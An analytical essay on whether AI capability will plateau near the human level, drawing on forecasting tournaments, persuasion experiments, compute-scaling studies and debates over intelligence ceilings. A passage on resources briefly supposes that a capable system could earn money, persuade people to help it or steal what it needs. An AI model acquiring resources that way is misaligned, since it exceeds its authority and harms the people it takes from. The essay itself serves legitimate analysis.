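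The seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. An AI reached the top ten in the summer of 2025, according to a Time article quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Preseen's system came third in spring 2026. An AI won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. These rankings don't show how large the winner's lead was.

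Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls these tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The forecaster thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do, since a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. People who couldn't read Amharic faced a limit on their information that the system didn't. The systems still make simple mistakes, such as failing to read certain web pages, so they have at least some room to improve.

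Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these. The experts he spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that machines wouldn't do much better than trained people. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* claims that events are already falsifying this, because language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting and were closing in on superforecasters. But models could catch up with trained people without contradicting the prediction.

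Still, the systems caught up faster than expected. According to the same post, the institute's extrapolation had put parity in mid-2027, about a year later than its July announcement. Progress didn't visibly slow as systems approached the human level, which is weak evidence against a ceiling there. A better test would be whether newer systems outperform a new group of superforecasters by a growing margin, preferably with the humans working in teams. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

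### Arguing with champion debaters

A 2023 review of earlier studies found AI no more persuasive than human communicators on average. That result was not a ceiling, at least for written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives the change in agreement compared with that group, in percentage points.

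| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. No individual in any group was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

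Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Normally it replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the estimated difference in persuasive effect between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points. The AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and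 better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

So per word, the AI argued no better than a well-prepared champion. Its advantage came from volume, which probably has diminishing returns. The effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and tripling the claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If that pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims. At the AI's usual density, that means nearly 6,000 words, or more than twenty minutes of reading, and readers would probably lose patience before the AI ran out of claims.

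### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each of 2,888 participants gave to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is uncertain, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence has a margin of error of only 3.4 pence.

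Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments. Among the people from those experiments who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

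These results show that even very skilled people were well below the best possible performance in short text conversations with strangers, so the general claim that trained humans are near the limit of persuasion was wrong for this setting. Results might differ for face-to-face conversations or messages from someone the reader already trusts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower, however. Changing your mind about a policy isn't against your interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little. *AI is not normal technology* points to suicides that people have linked to chatbots. Those cases are closer to what the prediction describes, but they don't show whether a human would have been any less persuasive.

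Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed their humans to use tools. The debaters could study the AI beforehand but had to write every message themselves, and the chat program blocked pasting. Since the AI's advantage came from speed and volume, a debater who could send passages drafted by software might well have matched it.

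## How the cases compare, and what more computing power bought

In the persuasion experiments, the AI's effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims it made, so each further gain of the same size took several times as many claims. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the performance of past systems in five fields with the computing power they used. Performance followed a similar pattern in every field, rising by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computing power.

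### The gain from ten times as much computing power

For each field, they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b · log10(computing power)

Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Share of variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 GDT_TS points | 87% | 5 |
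| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| BP's offshore exploratory drilling | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Some of these results rest on little data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found only five models whose computing power they could work out, one only roughly. The oil result covers only BP, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or looked wrong. It also depends on an adjustment for the easy sites running out, which lowers BP's success rate by 14 points a year if computing power stays the same.

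Performance kept rising because the computing power in use grew by 38% a year in chess and 145% a year in protein folding, while its price fell. Thompson and colleagues warn that progress will slow if computing power stops getting cheaper, since each further gain of the same size would then cost ten times as much as the last. Progress could slow in this way well before performance reaches its ceiling.

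### An argument about speed

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses these results to dispute the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He criticises a model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad replies that exponential growth in computing power has brought "at best" linear gains in performance. If so, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. He notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

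This argument is about how fast machines improve and gives no evidence of a ceiling, since a quantity that rises by the same amount every year will eventually pass any given level. Thorstad writes that his reasons for doubt don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, but that they put the burden of proof on people who expect one.

The computer scientist Ed Felten had made a similar argument from chess alone in a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP. He supposed that designing better machines might be like playing chess, where large increases in input bring modest increases in output. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T grows like T · log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line.

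Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo ratings is exponential growth in playing strength. Others thought AlphaZero, which had just appeared and wasn't on Felten's graph, made his trend obsolete. He answered both objections in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He argued that AlphaZero, too, had little room left to improve, because the best programs were approaching perfect play.

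Felten estimated the remaining room for improvement from how often players make mistakes. Suppose a player makes a losing mistake in 1% of positions and games last fifty moves. The player would average one such mistake every two games, so it should avoid losing about half its games against a perfect opponent and score at least 25%. By the Elo formula, that puts it less than 200 points below perfect play. Using Ken Regan's research on how often programs err, Felten put perfect play at about 3600, AlphaZero at about 3500 and Stockfish at about 3400. He expected ratings to flatten within a few years.

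Chess engine ratings did rise more slowly after 2021. But on the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 268 points between February 2018 and January 2026, more than the 200 that Felten thought it had left. The two rating lists differ, so the comparison is inexact. The estimate's weak point is probably its count of mistakes. Nobody can work out the true value of most chess positions, so a researcher has to rely on an engine's evaluations, which can't reveal mistakes the engine would make itself.

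### Rating points or odds

The objection about Elo ratings is harder to answer. Ten times the computing power adds 242 rating points, which multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about 4. The ratio is therefore proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.6. This is a power law, the relationship economists usually assume between inputs and outputs, and Thompson and colleagues contrast it with their own finding. Chess programs also gained 37.6 rating points a year on average, which is exponential growth of about 24% a year in the ratio.

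The figure for Go in the same data is also about 0.6, close to that for Connect Four and well below the 1.3 for Hex. Neumann and Gros calculate roughly 0.5 for simulated players learning football, though the input in that case was training data rather than computing power.

Felten accepted that the two scales make identical predictions, but argued that Elo is the more natural one because chess officials chose it. The US Chess Federation, for example, sorts players into classes each 200 Elo points wide. That is a good reason to use Elo for sorting players, but a weak reason to think that every Elo point represents the same amount of intelligence. A commenter, Sami Liedes, went further, writing that all we have is a ranking of players from worse to better, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess.

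The choice of scale also determines how fast intelligence grows in Felten's equation for self-improving machines. Intelligence is on both sides of the equation, because a machine's intelligence determines how quickly it improves. In chess, the input is computing power and the output is a rating, so applying the equation requires choosing how to convert one into the other. If we measure the output by the ratio of points won to points lost, the rate of improvement is proportional to intelligence to the power 0.6, and intelligence grows like T^2.5 instead of T · log(T). With the power of 1.3 from Hex, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. These results don't show how machines that design machines would behave, because nobody has measured how the intelligence of such machines affects their rate of improvement. But Felten's modest growth came from his choice of scale at least as much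 as from the chess data.

### Error rates and task lengths

Felten thought other tasks had an obvious natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that error rates raise the same problem. It estimates that a language model needs roughly 90 times as much training computation to halve its error rate. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would therefore reach 95% with 90 times the computation, and 97.5% with another 90-fold increase. A chart of these percentages seems to level off, because the gain drops from 5 points to 2.5, but the two gains are equal on a chart that counts halvings of the error rate.

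Which chart to use depends on what people want from the system. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two programmers who use AI to write code. The first checks the work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct, so the best possible result is 100%. The second wants to hand over the longest task the AI can do at an acceptable error rate, and task length has no obvious maximum. The same series of models could look close to the maximum to the first programmer and far from it to the second.

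They also prove that on any scale with a maximum, the gap between a developer whose computing power grows fast and one whose grows slowly must eventually shrink to nothing. So when the top models all score near 100%, the scale alone may be the reason their scores are so close.

A task can have limits even when the scale used to measure performance has no maximum. The estimate of 90 assumes that errors can keep falling towards zero, but a faulty answer key makes that impossible.

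Thorstad invited his critics to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. In March 2025, a year after his paper was accepted, METR, a group that tests AI models, published a candidate. A model's "time horizon" is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's is about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The horizons of later models grew roughly exponentially. But the exponential growth again depends on the choice of measure, because a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. The 2026 paper reanalyses METR's data, proposes different estimates of the horizons and questions how well they measure capability.

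Even with an agreed scale, the shape of a rising curve is a poor guide to where it will stop. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data on time horizons and puts the turning point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves, so a small relative error for a recent model with a horizon of hours outweighs a large one for an early model with a horizon of minutes, and the result depends heavily on a few recent models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that a team from Wharton made a forecast of this kind in early 2026 and that the trend soon exceeded it.

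### Lines that run past the maximum

Extending the straight lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted can produce impossible scores, as it does for protein folding. GDT_TS can't exceed 100, and the series ends at 92. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the line would reach 100 with about 16 times as much power and 112 with a thousand times as much. BP's adjusted success rate already exceeds 100% at some points on the chart.

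The weather line takes longer to reach an impossible result. In 2017 the average error in a three-day temperature forecast was 3.0 °F. If the error kept falling by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power, it would reach zero after about a billionfold increase, which would take around fifty years at the past rate of growth. Seven-day forecasts improved almost as fast, by 0.30 °F per tenfold increase. These trends show no sign of the two-week limit that meteorologists had calculated from the way small errors grow.

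A fitted line can't show a ceiling that the data haven't reached. In Connect Four, for instance, the gains stayed steady until play was almost perfect. Finding out how much room for improvement is left requires evidence other than the curve, such as a proof or a second experiment on the same protein.

The data don't establish that straight lines are the right shape. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data, by taking the logarithm of performance as well as of computing power. The power laws account for 80% of the variation in chess, 63% in Go, 88% in protein folding and 92% in three-day forecasts. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with those for the straight lines, but they give no strong reason to prefer either shape. The power laws for chess and Go mean little in any case, because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every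 rating would change the fitted power law without changing anyone's playing strength.

### Better methods in the same data

The systems in each series differed in more than computing power. The chess data run from a 1957 program that played like a novice to Komodo in 2019, and programmers rewrote their methods many times in between. The effect of computing power shown by the line therefore includes the effects of all the other improvements made as computing power grew.

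More computing power adds fewer rating points when the program stays the same. Rebel 6 gained about 119 points per tenfold increase in tests on old and new machines, and Stockfish 14 gained about 100 in tests with more time per move. Both gains are less than half of 242. The 88% in the table is therefore not the share of progress that computing power caused. In hippke's comparison, faster hardware accounted for only 23% of the gap between Rebel 6 in 1994 and Stockfish 13.

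The difference is larger for proteins. Thompson and colleagues report an experiment by Rosetta@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, in which a fixed method generated more candidate structures for each protein. They write that accuracy rose by 3 to 8% per tenfold increase, but the figures in their table come to only 0.3 to 0.8 points on the 100-point scale, so they seem to have misplaced a decimal point in the text. Either way, most of the 6.7 points in the main result came from new methods such as AlphaFold's rather than from running the same method for longer, though AlphaFold needed much more computing power than its predecessors had in order to work.

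Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other, so Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis using changes from one observation to the next. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power fell only from 246 to 209 points. In chess it fell from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained just 3% of the variation. For weather, only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear effect. This check may be too strict, because it doesn't allow time for programmers to adapt to new hardware.

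They also argue that weather centres test whether longer runs improve their forecasts before buying larger computers, and that nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that didn't help. This is convincing evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much.

A steady trend can also hide a series of plateaus. Astral Codex Ten cites airspeed records, which rose through three or four generations of engines. Each kind of engine improved until it reached its limit and a better kind replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h because no successor seemed worth the cost.

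More computing power can also be used to run more systems instead of better ones. Michael Morehouse, commenting on Felten's reply to his critics, asked why progress couldn't be explosive if it "stops growing up and starts growing out". Felten answered that unlimited numbers of near-perfect chess programs would change very little in human life. In the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a paper that defends the singularity hypothesis, one of its authors argues that copies would help AI research, because a thousand copies of an excellent researcher could work on different problems. A critic replies that copies share the same blind spots, so the benefit would shrink as their number grew. The regressions and rating lists can't settle this, because they measure how well one system does one task.

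### The seven cases side by side

The table brings together the verdicts on the seven cases. The confidence in the last column refers to the explanation of the plateau.

| Case | Is the best possible score known? | Where people stand | What limits the score | What restarted progress | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved games | Yes, by proof or calculation | Best checkers players close to perfect | Task | New methods, up to perfect play | Very high |
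| Chess | No, though probably a draw | Far behind engines | Measurement, because of draws; probably also the task in balanced games | Neural network in 2020; harder openings revealed hidden gains | High for measurement, moderate for the task |
| Go | Only in some endgames | Two or three stones behind | Method, at least in part | Changes in training; new network designs | High for method, low for the game's share |
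| Protein structure | Roughly, for single proteins | No human score; the standard is experiment | Task and measurement for single proteins; method and information elsewhere | AlphaFold 2; better alignments | Fairly high for single proteins, low elsewhere |
| Weather | A perfect forecast scores 1, but the reachable range is an estimate | No separate human score | Information, partly method | Better measurements and models | Fairly high that a limit exists, moderate for two weeks |
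| Image and coding tests | Estimated from audits | One trained person overtaken on ImageNet in 2015 | Measurement | Corrected answers; new tests | High |
| Forecasting and persuasion | No | Roughly level in forecasting; behind in text conversations | Perhaps information in forecasting; no limit at the human level in persuasion | More research per question; more claims per conversation | Low for forecasting, fairly high for persuasion |

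The table omits the intelligence limit because none of the seven cases offers evidence for one, though they don't rule one out either. In Go, for example, KataGo misses moves that an exact solver finds in small endgames, but nobody knows whether any machine could find the best move in every full-board position.

Most of the plateaus have more than one cause, and the mix changes over time. Chess engines stalled in 2018 because of the hand-written formula that scored positions. Since the neural network removed that obstacle, drawn games have hidden much of the progress. The rating curve looked much the same in 2019 and 2026, even though the reasons for the slowdown were different.

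We can be most confident in the diagnosis of a plateau where somebody found the right answers independently of the systems under test, as with the proof for checkers, the new labels for ImageNet and the repeat experiments for proteins. Forecasting has nothing comparable. The size of the gap between humans and the plateau doesn't help much with the diagnosis. Very good checkers players came close to perfect play, whereas the best Go player still needs a handicap of two or three stones against a program that itself makes mistakes.

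The cases also differ in what it takes to restart progress. Poker, chess and Go needed better methods. Weather forecasters need more accurate measurements to get much beyond ten days, however good their models are. On FrontierMath, correcting the questions and answers alone raised every model's score. In checkers, nobody can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent.

Several of the cases are also biased because researchers and money tend to leave a task once it looks finished. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used in chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and has fallen since. In Go, it peaked in 2008, when the makers of the program MoGo borrowed supercomputers, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. CASP dropped most single proteins from its 2026 round, and Google broke up the AlphaFold team. Later scores in these fields partly reflect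 declining interest in improving them, and a curve that flattens for that reason isn't a true plateau. Volunteers have kept improving Stockfish and KataGo, which makes chess and Go better evidence than tasks that everyone has abandoned.

The choice of cases also introduces a bias. All seven are tasks in which machines approached or overtook the best humans, because those are the plateaus people argue about. The list leaves out tasks in which progress stalled far below human level, so we can't use it to estimate how often machines get stuck early.

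## What narrow plateaus imply about general intelligence

People who infer a ceiling on general intelligence from narrow plateaus usually reason like this:

1. In narrow tasks, machines overtake people and then level off somewhat above them.
2. General intelligence is the ability to do many such tasks.
3. Therefore general intelligence will also level off somewhat above the human level.

A low ceiling here means that no system anyone could build would be far more capable than people across most tasks. The seven cases alone don't support that conclusion. Checkers results levelled off because perfect play leads to a draw, and ImageNet scores did because many labels were wrong. Neither fact shows how well a machine could run a company or design a vaccine. The argument would work only if the plateaus came from something that most tasks share.

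### What the tasks might share

One candidate is a limit on intelligence itself. In a 2026 essay that Asia Times republished, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Chollet sees intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so a system close to that value has little left to gain. He grants that smart individuals haven't quite reached it, and that machines will also have faster processing and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

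Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier, that people may already be close to the theoretical maximum in a few kinds of thinking, such as finding patterns in sparse data. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. The contrast may only show that choosing a restaurant is an easy problem, or largely a matter of taste. Chollet's comparison to a ball's roundness doesn't settle the question either, because nobody has measured how close people are to the limit.

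The LessWrong post *why do people think intelligence will be easy* expects the returns on extra computing power, labour or money to fall off steeply just beyond the human frontier. It presents this as a default intuition backed by armchair reasoning. (Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion also rest on diminishing returns, but they concern how fast machines improve, not where they stop.)

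In his Understanding AI essay, Timothy B. Lee says he thinks the shared limit is knowledge. More computing power always helps in chess because the rules are simple and both players see everything. In most other work, he argues, knowledge matters at least as much, and new knowledge comes slowly, through trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good light bulb filament. Knowledge also doesn't transfer well, since knowing French literature won't help anyone design a rocket. Lee therefore expects many specialised systems, none of them dominant. He still thinks machines may well surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks eventually, so he doesn't believe in a low ceiling in the strict sense.

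Chess is far too large to search completely, so chess programs use rules of thumb, such as counting a rook as five points, and AlphaZero learned its own. A reader made this point in a reply under the essay, adding that the physical world follows rules too. But AlphaZero could learn from practice games because the rules of chess gave it a perfect simulator, and nobody has one for a new drug or a battle.

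### Chaos and diminishing returns

*Why* extra intelligence might achieve little is the subject of *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), which puts numbers on the argument. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and choose actions accordingly, and then looks at how hard prediction is. One example is a number that changes at every step by the rule

new x = (old x)² − 1.9

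Starting from 0.5, x becomes −1.65, then about 0.82, and keeps moving between −2 and 2 without repeating. If x is a position in metres and someone measures the starting point to within one ångström, their predictions hold for 49 steps. Measuring a million times more precisely extends that to only 74 steps. Even measuring to the Planck length, which the paper takes as the smallest measurable distance, makes the forecast only about three times as long as the original 49 steps.

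The paper also reports running Stockfish on 100 middlegame positions with different search budgets. Beyond about half a million positions per move, each doubling of the budget changed the engine's choice of move only about 5% of the time. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning.

The chess result doesn't support that. By the paper's estimate, a player who finds a better move 5% of the time (two moves in a forty-move game), and never a worse one, scores 60 to 70%. Several doublings in a row would produce a much larger lead. Stockfish is also far stronger than any human despite its diminishing returns, so diminishing returns don't put the ceiling near the human level.

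The argument from chaos is better, because it describes an information limit that applies to every agent. But that limit applies only to unstable systems that nobody interferes with. A cyclist can't predict the bicycle's exact path a minute ahead but stays upright by making small corrections. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this point with a remark usually attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. But control needs fast feedback and enough force, so we can't control some unstable systems, such as hurricanes.

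In a stronger version of the low-ceiling argument, outcomes depend more on resources and information than on skill. A chess engine that starts with only a king loses to any competent player, and a brilliant system without money, laboratories or data might also fail. Lee adds that rocket companies and armies hold much of the relevant knowledge and won't readily share it. This version is about outcomes, not how capable a system can become. It is convincing for any single contest with fixed resources, but over a longer period resources partly depend on skill, since a capable system can earn money, persuade people to help it or steal what it needs.

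### Changing the problem

A limit on one narrow task needn't limit the goal that the task serves, because people outside games can often change the rules, which a chess engine can't do. In the earlier example of an intelligence limit, no computer could guess the long random password that locked a file, but someone who wants to read the file can steal the password. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency got around encryption by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and obtaining keys. Similarly, a self-driving car with weaker vision than a human driver can carry laser sensors, and a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor for robots to follow.

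Changing the problem doesn't help with every goal. A forecaster who wants to know next month's weather can't get the answer by solving an easier problem. If a problem has no fixed rules or final score, nobody can calculate how much improvement is possible. Being able to change some problems therefore weakens the evidence for a low ceiling on general intelligence, but doesn't show that the ceiling is high.

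Gwern also disputes an argument from complexity theory. Many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, become enormously harder as they grow. Critics including the technology writer Ramez Naam therefore expect even very capable machines to solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern replies that practical problems are rarely the worst case and that an approximate answer is usually enough. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

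That is a good answer to the claim that hard problems are out of reach. But it also gives the other side an example, because no machine, however intelligent, could shorten that route by more than about 0.05%. For some problems that look impossibly hard, ordinary software already leaves almost no room for improvement that matters.

People can also set new tasks when systems approach the maximum score on old ones. In mathematics, they can use problems that nobody has solved. Genewein and colleagues list recent examples, including a proof about a version of the Navier-Stokes equations and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs. Smith mentions an AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. These results show that human-written tests hadn't measured everything the systems could do. They are weaker evidence about fields where checking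 an answer takes years, and companies publicise their systems' successes rather than their failures.

### Small advantages over many decisions

Gwern's other main reply is that a small lead in each decision can decide the final result. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo was rated 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo 94% of the points against Carlsen. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. The ratings come from different pools of players and the calculation ignores draws, but a realistic number of draws wouldn't change the likely winner.

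The effect is larger when every step has to go right. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99^100, or about 37%, of such jobs. At 99.9% per step, the worker completes about 90%. On a test of single steps, the improvement is less than one percentage point and looks like a plateau. A commenter on *why do people think intelligence will be easy* similarly argues that people probably recognise everyday objects correctly more than 99.9% of the time, would notice their mistakes at 99% and could hardly function at 90%.

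This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. In practice people check their work, which helps the weaker worker more. Compounding also doesn't help when no advantage remains. The checkers programs Cake and KingsRow already drew almost every game, so another thousand games would mostly have produced more draws. If mistakes come from missing information, a more intelligent system will still make many of them.

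*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses the example of Einstein, who was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections but achieved far more. The example is hard to interpret because most of the credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it first. A physicist who would have made the same discovery two years later may have been nearly as capable but left little evidence of it.

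### Speed, copies and breadth

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives". Faster computers let a system think faster and hold more in working memory, and anyone can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. They estimate that each year the computing power available for a given price grows by half, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the amount needed to a third. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, there would be enough to run ten billion copies for every one at the start, though they stress that all three figures are uncertain.

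Copying also answers one of Naam's calculations. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only √2/2, or about 70%, as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could instead copy itself, producing a successor exactly as intelligent as itself.

Smith thinks breadth may matter more than raw intelligence. The German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors using small tricks spread among many employees, none of whom knows them all. A system that took in data from sensors all over a factory might find and combine such tricks much faster than people do. Smith also suggests that parts of nature may follow regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. His main example so far is human language, which seems to follow such regularities.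 If he is right, Chollet's groups of people with tools couldn't keep up, because they would have to put every idea into speech or writing.

All these advantages are limited by the obstacle Lee describes, which is that experiments nobody can simulate happen in real time. Genewein and colleagues list it among the fundamental limits. If developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, infinitely fast thinking shortens the project from ten years to eight. Better thinking might reduce the number of trials, but speed alone can't. Copying a system also copies its errors, so a thousand copies of KataGo would all misjudge the same ring of stones.

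The two sides are also partly talking about different things, so both could be right. Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of copies as one superintelligence, while Chollet's bound applies to how well a single mind turns information into skill.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A ceiling on general intelligence makes sense only if intelligence is something systems have more or less of. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and point out that there are many kinds of goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any single score is partly arbitrary.

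Suppose system A scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in everyday judgment, while system B scores 65 in both. A leads 67.5 to 65 if the two scores are weighted equally, but B leads 65 to 58.3 if judgment counts double. The weights can also determine whether there is a plateau. If the next version of A stays at 95 in mathematics and rises to 50 in judgment, an index of mostly mathematics tests will hardly move.

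Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that results on one kind of task don't justify claims about a system's general ability. We can't infer that a system is unintelligent from an absurd mistake, or that it is broadly capable from an excellent score on an IQ test. By the same reasoning, a plateau in chess doesn't by itself show that general intelligence will plateau. Every ability could still have a low ceiling of its own, but someone who believes this has to argue for it separately for each ability.

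In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people aren't general intelligences, only good at the tasks evolution prepared them for. Carlsen is excellent at chess by human standards but poor compared with a cheap computer. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

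If they are right, the human level has no special significance, and we have less reason to expect machines to stop just above it. But they also think that a system with limited resources does better by specialising, so a machine that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist. This would limit what one system can do with a given amount of resources, but not what a collection of specialists or a system with more resources could do.

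Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks. That is easier to test than the ability to do everything, and it would show improvement even after performance on a familiar task had reached its maximum. But somebody still has to choose the tasks. They include only useful tasks but don't define "useful", so the problem of how to weight different tasks returns.

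### Legg and Hutter's measure

The formula in *Universal Intelligence* sets the weights by halving an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. The measure has a maximum by definition, and AIXI reaches it. This is no coincidence, since Legg and Hutter describe the measure in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* as a variant of a ranking from the theory of AIXI.

The maximum doesn't tell us how far away people or present machines are, because nobody can compute anyone's score exactly. Even if somebody could, the difference between two scores would be difficult to interpret. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). Real tasks such as running a hospital surely take far more. A system could go from hopeless to perfect at one of them and its score would change only after hundreds of zeros. (Many complicated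 environments together can still carry noticeable weight, so a broad improvement would show up more.)

The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Chess takes only a few bits to describe in a language that has it built in, so it gets more weight. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, which theorists often treat as unimportant. But if the translator takes 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, about 10^30. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, concede that the choice of language may matter in practice.

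*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the preference for simplicity itself, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. The rule may make sense for choosing between theories, but it doesn't follow that simple tasks should count for more when we compare minds.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

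For actual AI systems, the closest thing to a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. No model has taken every test, and tests that challenged old models are too easy for new ones. Benchmark stitching, which Genewein and colleagues consider a sound basis for extrapolation, gets around this by using models that took both an old test and a new one as links. It estimates every model's ability C and every test's difficulty D together, typically from a curve like

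expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that test rise with ability.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 10 points a year. On this measure, general systems kept improving even as scores on many of the individual tests approached the maximum.

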